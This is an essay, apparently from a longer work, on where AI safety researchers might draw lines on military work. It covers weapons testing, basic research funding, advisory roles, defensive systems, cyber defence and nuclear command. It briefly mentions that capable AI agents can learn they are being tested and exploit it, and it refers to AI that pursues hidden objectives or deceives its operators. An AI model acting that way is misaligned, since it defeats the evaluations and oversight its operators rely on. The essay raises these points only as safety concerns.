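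The staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought troops had become more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

Staff also feared that the armed services could avoid some testing requirements by using one of the Pentagon's faster routes for buying weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the office was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route.

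GAO's findings concern the office's capacity and the resulting risk, and don't identify any faulty AI weapon that reached troops because of the cuts. They still weaken the claim that testers can stop a bad system, because testers can't stop a weapon they never examine. The cuts could also be a reason for outside researchers to help, because the remaining staff lack expertise in some of the systems they oversee. But a university team doing this work on a one-year AI Forge grant would not have the office's legal powers.

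AI Forge has a possible conflict of interest of its own. DARPA tells AI companies that they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future systems by taking part. The companies know their models best, so it makes sense to consult them. But they also hope to sell those models to the government, so they should not have the final say over the tests the models must pass.

### Whether AI safety methods are strict enough

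Khlaaf and West published a more basic objection in April 2025. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering while weakening its standards. The military may then believe a system has passed a demanding test when it has passed a much looser one.

To a safety engineer, safety means preventing a system from causing harm in its surroundings. An aligned system can still be dangerous. The launcher model might follow every instruction correctly but be unable to tell that a launcher is parked beside a hospital. Khlaaf and West say people in AI often treat safety and alignment as the same thing.

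Khlaaf and West find a similar problem with the "safety case". In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. The acceptable level of risk comes first, and the safety case must then show that the system meets it. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead described setting a robustness target on the basis of a safety case. They object that this confuses proving that a system meets a standard with choosing the standard.

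In computer security, "red-teaming" is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. AI companies usually use the term for attempts to get harmful answers out of a model so that developers can improve its safeguards. That may be useful, but it cannot show how often a targeting system will mark a bus as a target. A high score on a general benchmark cannot show this either, because the benchmark was not designed for that task.

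Khlaaf and West also want public bodies to set the limits of acceptable risk after democratic debate. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that engineers in a democracy should measure risks and leave society to decide which ones to accept. In the launcher example, this means neither the company nor its testers should choose how many wrongly marked vehicles are tolerable.

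One reply is that these criticisms call for better assurance. The critics' own remedy supports this, since they ask the military to keep its established standards and to test systems for specific uses. A safety researcher could accept every criticism and still test the launcher model, provided that she worked to those standards. She would also bring expertise that older methods may lack, because safety researchers directly study how AI systems behave when tested. DARPA warns that capable AI agents can learn that they are in a test and exploit it, a problem that does not arise with conventional weapons such as rifles.

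The reply is weaker if the military fields systems before anyone has agreed on limits or gathered the evidence. AI Now has argued that the lack of evidence strongly supports a moratorium on military uses of AI until rigorous work can show that they are safe enough. A tester can support a moratorium, since ending it would require that work. But without a moratorium, if her employer can field the system whatever she reports, her tests may do little more than make it look safe.

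### A weapon that nobody could test

In 1985, the software engineer David Parnas joined a panel on the computing needed for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles. The panel paid $1,000 a day. Parnas resigned within about two months because he had decided that leaving was the only honest answer a tester could give. He sent eight short essays explaining why, which *American Scientist* published later that year.

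Parnas did not object to weapons work in general. He had long advised the US Navy's research laboratory, including on software for the A-7 attack aircraft. Many academic scientists boycotted the missile-defence programme on broader grounds, but he based his case against it on the limits of what software engineers could know about the system.

The software would have to track thousands of objects and tell warheads from decoys whose characteristics nobody could know in advance. It would run on a network that was under attack. Engineers would have no time to correct mistakes during a battle that might last less than an hour. Above all, they could not test the system under realistic conditions before it was needed in a war.

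Parnas argued that large programs become dependable because people use them, find faults and fix them over the years. He did not think better programming methods or mathematical proofs would solve the problem. A proof shows only that a program matches its specification, and nobody could be sure the shield's specification was right. The United States could therefore never trust the shield enough to give up its missiles, and the Soviet Union could not safely ignore it.

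The panel continued without Parnas and reported that engineers could build the software if they divided the system into loosely connected parts, because tests of small groups of parts would then show how the whole would behave. Parnas replied that parts that must share information in battle are not independent, so testing them separately would not be enough. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment came closer to his view, warning of a significant chance that the software would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war.

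Parnas had access to the programme and was free to publish, but he had no power to stop it. His reasoning still suggests a rule for researchers who will test but not build, which is to decline to certify any system that nobody can test realistically. The rule would let them test the launcher model, because they could try it on thousands of real vehicles before an army relied on it, but would exclude a system that could not be tested realistically before a nuclear war.

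## Advice and basic research, but not development

Parnas's panel advised on the missile shield's software but did not write it. An AI safety researcher could likewise advise defence officials and build nothing for them. She could also accept military money for basic research but turn it down for applications. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, call the split between basic and applied research the main distinction researchers draw when deciding whether to take military funding. Both boundaries rest on the assumption that people who stay far from the finished system are less responsible for what it does.

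### The Pentagon's research categories

The Pentagon divides its research and development budget into eight categories, numbered 6.1 to 6.8. The first three make up its science and technology budget. *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (Sargent, 2022) gives the official definitions, which the table illustrates with one invented project.

| Category | What the Pentagon pays for | Example |
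|---|---|---|
| 6.1, basic research | Knowledge of fundamentals, with no specific product in mind | A team studies how neural networks represent their own uncertainty |
| 6.2, applied research | Possible solutions to a recognised military need, short of developing a particular system | The team checks whether those signals can show when software is likely to misidentify a vehicle in drone video |
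| 6.3, advanced technology development | Components and prototypes for field experiments or simulated trials | Engineers build a warning based on the signals into a prototype drone console and try it in an exercise |

The definition of 6.1 requires research "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind", so researchers with 6.1 funding don't have to build anything for soldiers. But their funder hopes that somebody eventually will. The definition limits the work to fields "related to long-term national security needs" and lists tracking, surveillance and guidance among the military capabilities that may follow.

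### AICRAFT

In March 2026, alignment researchers received a direct offer of 6.1 (basic research) money. DARPA was funding a small project called AICRAFT, run by AE Studio, a company that does alignment research and builds software. Six researchers would each get a team of engineers for two weeks to test a risky idea that might otherwise go untried. Each researcher would spend about two hours a week on the project and receive $1,000, while the engineers would put in more than 60 hours of work. The most promising idea might get another three months.

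The organisers believed this was the first time DARPA had engaged directly with the alignment research community, and hoped success would lead to much larger government funding. They argued that armed forces need alignment more than most customers do, because they cannot field a system that pursues hidden objectives or behaves differently in unfamiliar conditions.

One reader of the project's advertisement on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, objected that it did not belong there, comparing it to an oil company recruiting people for cleaner extraction at an environmental conference. The reader considered militaries effectively the worst actors for misuse and thought they wanted AI that was dangerous by design. An AI aligned only with its military operators would still be dangerous, the reader argued, so it would also need firm moral principles, such as peace and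 lawful behaviour. The reader also thought the United States was already violating international law in Iran and Venezuela.

The organisers' own argument makes this objection stronger, since researchers who make unreliable systems reliable remove an obstacle to using them in war.

Vaiana, who had posted the announcement, replied that AICRAFT was 6.1 research, the same kind of fundamental science that the National Science Foundation funds, and not the 6.2 or 6.3 work that DARPA also pays for. Vaiana argued that even someone who shared the reader's values would therefore have no reason to reject the project, unless they wanted to stop all basic alignment research.

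Another, blunter reply argued that if alignment researchers refuse the Pentagon's money, the Pentagon will build AI anyway, with fewer and worse alignment properties, and the researchers will have helped cause what they feared for the sake of "clean hands". The reply also dismissed the call for peaceful AI as a wish, because it came with no technical method for making a model peaceful. It judged research by whether it would make a catastrophe from advanced AI less likely. By that standard, even a pacifist has reason to want military AI that doesn't deceive its operators.

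The second reply repeats the replaceability argument, and it would justify crossing the line at 6.1 that the first reply defends. If the Pentagon will build these systems whatever researchers do, and better alignment always helps, researchers should take 6.2 and 6.3 money too.

A different weakness of the first reply is that alignment research may not stay basic for long. In Rosenblatt (2025), *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, AE Studio's chief executive argued that alignment techniques often make models more capable. His main example was training on human feedback, which researchers developed to make models less harmful and companies adopted largely because it made the models more useful. If he is right, an alignment result could become a military product faster than most basic science does. AE Studio advertises that it develops alignment research into systems for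 government and national security, and a Pentagon marketplace has listed one of its methods as ready for contracts. The company clearly does both basic research and development, though this doesn't mean that any AICRAFT idea will follow the same route.

Another reader asked who would own AICRAFT's results and what it would take to publish them. Anyone considering such an offer should find out, because a published method can also make civilian AI safer, while an unpublished one might help only the military.

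### What the Pentagon asks for when it funds basic research

Widder and colleagues examined how the Pentagon describes the research it wants. They began with 46,175 calls for proposals from a US government database and kept the 9,292 that came from the Pentagon. Keeping only the PDFs left them with 7,187 documents, dating from late 2007 to late 2023.

They made the documents searchable and grouped calls with nearly identical titles so they could follow a programme from year to year. They also used a topic model, a statistical tool that sorts passages into themes by the words in them. These methods helped them pick documents to read closely.

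Some calls for basic research named battlefield uses. A 2024 fellowship programme invited "blue sky" proposals but suggested that brain research could help integrate soldiers with AI agents. An Army call to historically black colleges and universities noted that laser sensing could support artillery targeting. Other programmes funded basic and applied research together and barely distinguished between them.

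Widder and colleagues call this process enlistment. Applicants learn to think about their research in the Pentagon's terms because that improves their chances of a grant, while the word "basic" lets them avoid asking what the research is for. Universities can also stretch the category of non-weapons research. Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon, put Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, in that category because the university had not put any weapons on it.

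The calls also tend to praise a technology and then name a flaw that more research should fix. Two DARPA calls described flaws that an alignment researcher would recognise. In 2021 the agency wanted ships, ground vehicles and drone swarms that could respond to events their designers had not predicted. In 2022 it called trust key to the Pentagon's success in adopting autonomy. Solving either problem would let the military rely more on autonomous machines.

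The study covers only what the Pentagon asked for, not which projects it funded or what the researchers then did. Widder and colleagues present their readings as indicative and don't estimate what share of basic research calls mention the battlefield. Universities also influenced the Pentagon, since new AI techniques appeared in its calls soon after they became popular in universities. A professor might have added a paragraph about soldiers to her application and then studied exactly what she wanted. To learn whether military money changes alignment research, someone would need to compare Pentagon-funded projects with similar ones that had civilian grants.

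The study is a good reason not to treat the 6.1 (basic research) label as proof that a funder has no military use in mind. It doesn't show that Pentagon funding makes an alignment paper more useful for weapons, since the military can use any published paper.

### Three kinds of advice

An adviser seems to have more control over her contribution than a basic researcher, because she can choose which questions to answer. Suppose a defence ministry wants a language model to summarise intercepted messages for its intelligence analysts. The ministry might ask her whether to use the model at all, what limits to set, or how to make it work better.

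On the first question, she might tell the ministry not to use the model because it invents details when a translation is poor. On the second, she might say that an analyst must read the original message before anyone acts on a summary. On the third, she might suggest clearer instructions, a list of local place names and extra training on the messages that the model got wrong. If the ministry follows these suggestions, the system will improve, and she will have helped to develop it even if somebody else made the changes.

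Advice about limits can do harm, since a sensible set of rules may persuade a hesitant minister to approve the system. But the adviser can still say that no limits would make it safe enough. Someone whose job is to make the system work usually can't, because her client has already decided to use it.

The contracts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, combine all three kinds of work. Biddle reports that the companies agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, forecast risks and take part in simulated scenarios. The Pentagon hoped these exchanges would also lead to "iterative refinement" of the companies' models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

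OpenAI's staff moved closer to operations in February 2026, when the company agreed to supply models for classified networks. An amendment to its contract provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military and help government employees set up and use the system. The military can send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world. OpenAI said the safety researchers it had promised to keep in the loop would also "help improve systems over time".

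One of these engineers might work at a headquarters where the model keeps confusing two villages with similar names. She would be advising on limits if she warned the officers not to rely on it for locations, but doing development work if she rewrote its instructions to fix the problem. After the fix, the officers may start to trust it with locations. She would find it hard to give only the warning while sitting beside officers who need the fix.

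OpenAI presents these staff as a safeguard because they can help make sure the military keeps to the agreed limits. That may be true, and a researcher who stayed away would not notice any violations. But watching for misuse and improving the product are different jobs, and the contract seems to combine them. One document that Biddle obtained lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement" of special models for national security as a single item. OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the document's wording about minimal refusals. The later classified contract has the same heading, but the text beneath it is blacked out. The records don't show what the engineers have done.

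A researcher who wants to advise on a military system without helping to develop it would probably do better to answer specific questions in writing than to join the team that runs it.

### Whether distance reduces responsibility

In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Chiara Lepora, of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin present a theory of complicity that can be used to test both lines. They define complicity as a secondary contribution that causes, or could cause, someone else's wrongdoing. People who carry out a wrong together are co-principals, not just accomplices, and each bears full responsibility.

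*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, gives their account of blame as a formula:

Blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the contributor's responsibility, which depends on whether she acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing and knew the act was wrong. B is how bad the wrong is. C is the size of her contribution, including how essential it was, how close it was to the harm and how easily she could reverse it. S is how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

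Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the military commits a grave wrong, so B is 1. A basic researcher who only half understood where her work might lead has an R of 0.5. If her C is 0.1 and she didn't share the purpose, her blame is 0.05. An engineer at the headquarters who knew everything, with an R of 1 and a C of 0.6, has a blame of 0.6. A distant adviser who contributed as little as the basic researcher, but fully understood the plan and half shared its purpose, would also have a blame of 0.6, with 0.1 from her contribution and 0.5 from the shared purpose.

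Distance therefore lowers blame, but other factors can offset this. One is whether the contribution is essential, meaning that the wrong could not have happened without it in any similar situation. A single mathematician's discovery might be essential to a weapon that any of a hundred engineers could install. Most alignment papers probably aren't essential to any particular attack, but they are hard to reverse. A researcher can't withdraw a published method from public knowledge the way an engineer can leave a headquarters.

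A researcher's knowledge of the military's interests also matters. If she responds to a research call that mentions artillery targeting, she can't plausibly say later that she didn't know the Army was interested in it.

The summary treats a researcher who improves facial recognition as a contributor to later harm, who may or may not deserve blame. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. OpenAI's engineers have a job more like the consultants', but if the military uses their system in a just defence, there is no wrong for them to be complicit in. The reader who objected to AICRAFT and a supporter of US military policy would therefore disagree about how much blame an engineer deserves, even if they agreed on how much she had contributed.

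Lepora and Goodin also allow that complicity can be the lesser evil, as when aid workers give supplies to a warlord because people will otherwise starve. But they reject the idea that the aid workers' pure intentions mean they do nothing wrong. A researcher could similarly defend joining AICRAFT by accepting that she may be helping a military do wrong but arguing that badly aligned weapons would be worse. She would then need evidence that her work was making the weapons better aligned, and a 6.1 label is not evidence of that.

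## Defensive systems, but not offensive ones

A researcher can also judge military work by the system's purpose, regardless of how directly she contributes to it. She might help build systems that protect people, such as missile interceptors or tools that patch an army's networks, but not systems that attack.

An interceptor that destroys a missile above a city may save hundreds of lives without killing anyone, because the missile has no crew. Someone who patches a hospital's network hasn't attacked anyone. Defensive systems also need safety researchers' skills, because operators get so little time to correct a machine's mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a returning British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

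### What "defensive" can mean

People may call a weapon defensive because of its function, the operation it serves, or the war in which an army uses it. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot's function was defensive, since it protected troops from air attack. But those troops were advancing on Baghdad, in an invasion that many people thought unjust. Ukraine's long-range drones have an offensive function, since they strike airfields deep inside Russia. But they often do so to stop bombers from launching missiles at Ukrainian cities, and Ukraine is fighting because Russia invaded it.

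A researcher who judges a system by its function would work on the Patriot and refuse to work on the Ukrainian drone, while one who judges by the justice of the war might do the opposite. Function is easier to check than the purpose of an operation or the justice of a war, because the design shows what a weapon fires at. She would have to see the orders to learn an operation's purpose, and she can't know which wars an army will fight with her system in ten years.

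### Turner's definition and a counter-drone system

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, which Alex Turner drafted for Google, defines defensive systems by what they do. A system qualifies only if it detects and engages weapons, munitions or unmanned vehicles "actively in flight toward protected assets or personnel". The definition excludes preemptive strikes and attacks on launchers or command posts, regardless of how military doctrine classifies them.

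Turner's general rule was that a person must control each decision to use force. He used this definition to exempt defensive systems, presumably because nobody can approve every shot at a salvo of rockets. Google could still supply AI for other weapons if a person really controlled each attack.

Suppose an army wants to protect a base from drones. Radar and cameras track everything in the sky, a model classifies each object, and a small interceptor drone rams the ones the software marks as hostile. Under Turner's definition, the system may act alone against an attack drone heading for the base, but not against a helicopter, which has people in it, or against the crew who launched the drone. Some other threats are harder to place. A drone that circles at a distance to direct artillery fire isn't clearly flying towards anything it threatens, and a boat packed with explosives isn't in flight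 at all. A person would have to decide in these cases, which is a modest drawback given the benefit of a clear rule. The definition also applies regardless of who owns the base, so an invading army could use the exemption to protect its own tanks.

Engineers could turn most parts of this system to attack, with varying amounts of work:

- Tracking needs almost no change. If an operator runs a drone's path backwards, it leads to the place where somebody launched it. Armies have long used radar in this way to find enemy guns. Turner would forbid an automatic strike on the launch crew, but an officer could pass the location to the artillery.
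- Classification may need only a new setting. To spare airliners and friendly jets, the model has to recognise crewed aircraft, and the army could then add enemy crewed aircraft to the list of things to hit. To find trucks or soldiers, the model would need new training images.
- Interception depends on the method. A gun bolted to a roof can't advance on anyone. An interceptor drone that steers itself into a moving object could chase a truck if engineers gave it a different target and an explosive charge. A radio jammer can blind the other side's drones just before an assault.

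A researcher can make reuse harder by training a small model on drones and little else. She has less control over reuse if she starts from a large model that already recognises trucks, aircraft and people.

### OpenAI and Anduril

In December 2024, OpenAI agreed to adapt its most advanced models for counter-drone work with the weapons maker Anduril. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024), the companies planned to train the models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations. They wanted to help forces "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time". Those three tasks cover every part of the system at the imaginary base.

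Some OpenAI employees objected on internal forums the same day. According to The Decoder, which cites messages seen by the Washington Post, they doubted that the company could limit the work to drones and asked how it would prevent use against crewed aircraft. One employee accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer.

It was fair to ask about crewed aircraft. The announcement, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), listed "legacy manned platforms" as well as unmanned systems among the threats that American and allied forces face. The companies said they would focus on counter-drone systems, so the phrase doesn't prove that they planned to shoot at crewed aircraft. It does show that they described the problem more broadly than the product. Under Turner's definition, a system that fired at a crewed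 aircraft autonomously would have crossed the line.

OpenAI later described a different limit while negotiating to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. In February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that it would deploy them only in the cloud and not on "edge systems", which can include aircraft and drones, according to Fortune (2026). He also said the government was willing to write a ban on powering autonomous weapons into the contract. These terms concerned the Pentagon deal, not the Anduril partnership, but they would suit counter-drone work poorly. An interceptor in its last seconds of flight can't wait for a distant data centre to respond. A rule against edge systems would keep OpenAI's models out of the interceptor, where the defensive case is strongest, while still allowing them to help officers plan an attack from a headquarters.

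### When a shield helps an attacker

The American political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1978 why the difference between attack and defence matters to countries as well as to individual consciences. A state that arms itself for safety often frightens its neighbours into arming too, which leaves everyone less safe. Scholars call this the security dilemma. Jervis argued that it nearly disappears when states can protect themselves with weapons that are no use for attack. Peaceful states can then recognise each other by what they buy, get early warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons, and agree to ban them.

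Diplomats had tried to separate the two kinds of weapon at disarmament talks between the world wars. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought this hopeless, because whether a weapon looks offensive or defensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Britain's foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that some weapons were clearly one or the other, even if nobody could draw an exact line between the two kinds. Jervis mostly agreed with Simon and suggested mobility as a guide, since a fort can't be used to invade another country. Anti-aircraft missiles are more ambiguous, because Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences that covered the battlefield. By this test, a counter-drone system fixed to a power station is more defensive than the same system on a lorry that can travel with an armoured column.

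Nuclear weapons complicate the argument, because each side is safe only while it can retaliate. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a shield that stops 90 percent of incoming warheads. If the country with the shield waits to be attacked, 100 warheads get through. If it strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's warheads on the ground, the rival can fire only 100 back, and 10 get through. Ten nuclear explosions would still be a catastrophe, but the shield makes striking first look far less damaging than waiting. The rival can make the same calculation, and it may build more missiles or plan to fire them sooner. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such shields in 1972, partly for this reason. Russia and China raised a similar objection in 2025 to Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a shield over the United States.

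The objection is much weaker for drone defences around a base, because nobody's survival depends on being able to hit that base with drones. A researcher who accepts defensive work could therefore work on those defences and still refuse to work on a national missile shield.

Buying defensive weapons may also reveal less about a country's intentions than Jervis hoped. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) points out that when defence has the advantage, every state, including those with aggressive plans, has reason to buy defensive weapons. Now that cheap drones threaten every army, buying interceptors is very weak evidence of what the buyer intends.

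### The pledge against missile-defence money

The best-known refusal of defensive work was scientists' refusal in the 1980s to work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield programme. David Parnas left its software panel in 1985. The programme began recruiting university scientists that year and quickly received about 3,000 enquiries. Physics Today reported that postdoctoral researcher David Wright and graduate student Lisbeth Gronlund led a campaign at Cornell against taking the programme's money. Their campaign joined with a similar one at the University of Illinois.

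Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous" and said that a respected university's participation would make it look legitimate while its backers sought support in Congress, according to the text published by the American Physical Society. At Princeton, 42 of the 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics signed. One of them, the Nobel laureate Philip Anderson, called the scheme "hare-brained nonsense" and wanted the public to know that scientists did not expect it to work, according to the newspaper report *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*.

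By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge to refuse SDI funding, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Staff at government and industrial laboratories circulated a milder letter that asked Congress to limit the programme. They rarely controlled where their funding came from, so for some, signing the pledge might have meant promising to resign.

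Most physicists seem to have preferred to draw the line between research and deployment instead. In a telephone poll of 549 members of the American Physical Society, 62 percent opposed deploying the shield and 23 percent supported it, but 77 percent favoured basic laboratory research on it. Jack Ruina shared the worries about the programme's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged "extreme caution" in restraining university research or pressuring colleagues.

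John Kogut, one of the organisers, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*) that slowing the programme would give Congress time to reconsider it. Congress did cut the president's request for 1987 from $5.35 billion to $3.5 billion, according to Physics Today. But that was still more than three times the roughly $1 billion of missile-defence work the programme had inherited in 1984, and legislators also had budgetary and arms-control reasons for the cut. An official in the programme said that very little of its research was basic, so it could probably manage without many of the professors who refused. In November 1985, 58 percent of Americans still thought such a shield could work, only slightly fewer than in January. The pledge probably achieved more by giving sceptics in Congress something to cite than by depriving the programme of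 scientists.

The signers refused because they thought this shield would fail to protect anyone and would speed up the arms race, not because they objected to protecting people from missiles. A researcher who accepts defensive work still has to ask whether a particular defence will work and how an opponent will react to it.

### Forge's objection

John Forge opposes weapons research even when it is meant for defence. In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007), he argues that only missions, not weapons, can be defensive, and that aggressors need defensive missions too, because a country that attacks its neighbour must protect its own forces from counterattack. He concludes that it is wrong to design a system meant for defence, since someone might use it in an unjust war.

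Forge once left more room for exceptions. In his 2004 article *The Morality of weapons research*, he allowed such research if there was a strong assurance that people would use the results only in a just cause and by just means. In 2007 he suggested that scientists might design weapons when their country faced an immediate threat, provided that they kept the patent, licensed the design only until the threat had passed and had the remaining weapons destroyed. He expected readers to call this utopian, but it is less utopian for AI than for rifles, since a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it when a war ends. By 2021 he had concluded that a moral person should do no weapons research at all.

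Jai Galliott, who has worked for armed forces on autonomous systems, challenged that conclusion in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021). He thinks that people with the skill to prevent harm have a duty to use it, for instance by making a weapon abort its attack when it recognises a Red Cross symbol, and that a designer who walks away leaves the job to a less reputable manufacturer. Galliott also complained that Forge's argument makes no distinctions of degree and would count against cars, which kill people too. Forge answered that killing is the primary purpose of weapons but not the purpose of cars. He added that on his view of morality, failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy.

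Forge's answer about cars works, but it raises a problem for his view of counter-drone systems. An interceptor that can hit only small unmanned drones is designed to destroy machines, and it may never hurt anyone. Forge says it can still help an aggressor, but if that is enough to make a design wrong, he would also have to condemn field hospitals, which can help an aggressor too. If a design is wrong only when its primary purpose is to harm people, the interceptor may be acceptable. This exception is narrow, because it would no longer apply if engineers added crewed helicopters to the interceptor's targets.

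### Finding flaws in software

Cyber defence needs separate treatment because defenders and attackers begin with the same work. Suppose the program that runs a base's fuel pumps doesn't check the length of the messages it receives. A defender finds this flaw and proves it is serious by writing a message that takes control of the pumps. She reports the flaw, the maintainers write a patch, and the base installs it. An attacker also finds the flaw and writes the message, but tells no one. Even the patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't updated.

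Turner's rule on force covers cyber operations only if they carry a foreseeable risk of physical harm to people, so it doesn't distinguish defensive work, such as patching one's own email server, from offensive work, such as breaking into a foreign ministry's server.

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to favour defenders by restricting access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, even though it was general-purpose, according to *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could secure important software before attackers had anything similar. In June, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing*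 (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join.

The project was defensive because of the users Anthropic chose and what they agreed to do with the results. The model's skills weren't especially defensive, since an attacker could have used them too.

Fixing the flaws proved much slower than finding them. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. A commenter on *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) contrasted the 23,019 possible flaws with 75 patches. Another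 suspected that the maintainers, many of them volunteers, were overwhelmed.

The defenders' head start was also short. In June, about nine weeks after restricting access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that diverted some requests to a weaker model.

A list of unrepaired flaws is valuable to an attacker, and a military has reasons to keep such a list. The US National Security Agency reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before hackers stole the tool it used and published it. Microsoft had issued a patch by then, but in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used the tool against computers that had not installed the patch, including many in British hospitals.

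A safety researcher who joins a military cyber team should ask whose systems she will examine, and whether the team will promptly report every flaw she finds to someone who can fix it. If the team can keep some flaws secret, she could be supplying attacks even though her work is the same as a defender's.

### The comparison with biodefence

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, has restricted biologists' work according to its purpose. It bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Because the ban depends on purpose, it also covers organisms that nobody had created when it was written.

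This boundary is hard to apply because scientists may want to build a weapon to learn how to stop it. In September 2001, the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and tested it without live germs. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same, and it planned to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat vaccines. US officials said all this was defensive. Critics replied that the Biological Weapons Convention separately bans weapons designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes, and government officials had reportedly disagreed about whether the bomblet was legal.

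The dispute returned in 2004, when the government planned a new biodefence centre in Maryland that would study, among other things, how an enemy might modify, package and disperse germs. In *Biodefense Crossing the Line*, Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel warned that such work could break the convention and would look like a weapons programme to other countries. Leonard had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention.

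Other countries had reason to be suspicious. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, partly through institutes that claimed to do civilian research. The convention has no inspectors, and even an inspector who found a tank for growing bacteria might not be able to tell what its owners wanted it for.

The amount of anthrax a laboratory holds is easier to judge than its purpose, and a vaccine laboratory has no need for tonnes of it. Quantity offers no similar test for software, because copying it takes almost no effort. For a military cyber team, the closest measure may be the share of the flaws it finds that it reports to someone who can fix them.

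## No AI in nuclear command

Some researchers would accept a range of military work but keep AI out of nuclear command, the system that controls nuclear weapons. Almost everyone who writes about military AI supports some version of this boundary, but they disagree about how much of the system it should cover.

### Six layers

| Layer | What happens there | What AI might do |
|---|---|---|
| Early-warning sensors | Satellites look for the heat of a launch and radars track objects in flight | Tell a missile's heat from a fire or reflected sunlight |
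| Analysis of warning | Officers judge whether the signals mean an attack, and how large it is | Compare the signals with intelligence and past false alarms |
| Communication | Secure networks connect sensors, commanders, leaders and crews | Spot intruders and reroute messages around damage |
| Planning | Staff match weapons to targets and prepare options | Draft options and estimate casualties |
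| Decision | A leader, in the United States the president alone, chooses what to do | Recommend or choose a response |
| Release | Crews check that the order is genuine and launch | Send or carry out the order |

A broad ban would keep AI out of all six layers, while a narrow ban would keep it out of only the decision and release. Under the narrow ban, AI could still have a lot of influence on a launch, because a president would learn of an attack through the first three layers and choose from options prepared in the fourth.

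A broad ban would mean removing existing technology as well as refusing new technology. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early-warning systems already use semi-automated tools to detect and track possible launches, and that the United States is now modernising its whole nuclear command system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI integration has begun before anyone has the safeguards to manage it.

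### What governments have promised

Governments have mostly promised the narrow version. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before. The affirmation was a political statement, not a treaty, and neither side explained how it would show the other that it was keeping its word.

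The following month, U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* put related language into law, making it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. This means a person must actively do something before a weapon launches. But Congress set no limit on how far AI may shape the president's decision and attached no penalty. It also welcomed AI in early-warning networks and planning. Encode, the campaign group that helped to draft the section, made it sound firmer in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, promising that final authorisation would remain "firmly under human control".

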